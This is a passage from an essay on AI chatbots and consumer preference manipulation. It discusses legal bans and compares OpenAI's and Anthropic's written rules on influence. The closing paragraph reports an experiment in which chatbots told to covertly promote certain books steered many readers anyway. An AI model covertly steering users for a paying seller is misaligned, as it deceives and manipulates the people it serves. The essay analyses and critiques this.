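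Adding "preferences" to the ban would create a problem, because a preference can only be distorted relative to an undistorted one. A court can ask what a buyer would have done without the chatbot, but a buyer who had no view on boot width may have no earlier preference to compare with, and the preference she would have formed in a shop isn't obviously the correct one. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman are right that the Act doesn't adequately address slow changes in what people want. But a requirement that large companies measure these changes would be easier to apply than a ban on distorting preferences, and would provide evidence for cases under the existing rule.

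### What AI developers' rules say

AI companies also write their own rules about influence, such as OpenAI's Model Spec, which the company's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes as its formal framework for model behaviour. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, about the February 2025 version, says models should help users make their own best decisions and avoid "steering users with an agenda". Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update* adds that this rules out steering people by emphasising some perspectives and leaving out others. Zvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* notes that the same version also tells models not to help with the targeted manipulation of political views.

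Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models focuses more on how Claude influences people. It allows Claude to change people's minds with evidence, sound arguments, and accurate, relevant appeals to emotion or self-interest, but not with techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses. It treats Claude's reluctance to disclose an influence as a warning sign, and accepts users' reliance on Claude if they would endorse it on reflection.

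The two approaches would prohibit different behavior. A chatbot that said only true things about a car while repeatedly bringing up status would break a rule against selective emphasis, though it might not clearly exploit a weakness. However, no chatbot can mention every feature of a car, so some selective emphasis is unavoidable. Anthropic's appeal to reflection faces the circularity problem if the chatbot has also shaped the standards by which the user reflects.

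A company's written rules also don't guarantee that its model will follow them. The sponsored-book experiment included GPT-5.2, which is newer than OpenAI's February 2025 rules. Chatbots instructed to covertly promote certain books still steered many readers, with no reliable difference between models. To find out whether a company's rules protect users' preferences, someone has to test the model with the instructions a paying seller would give it.
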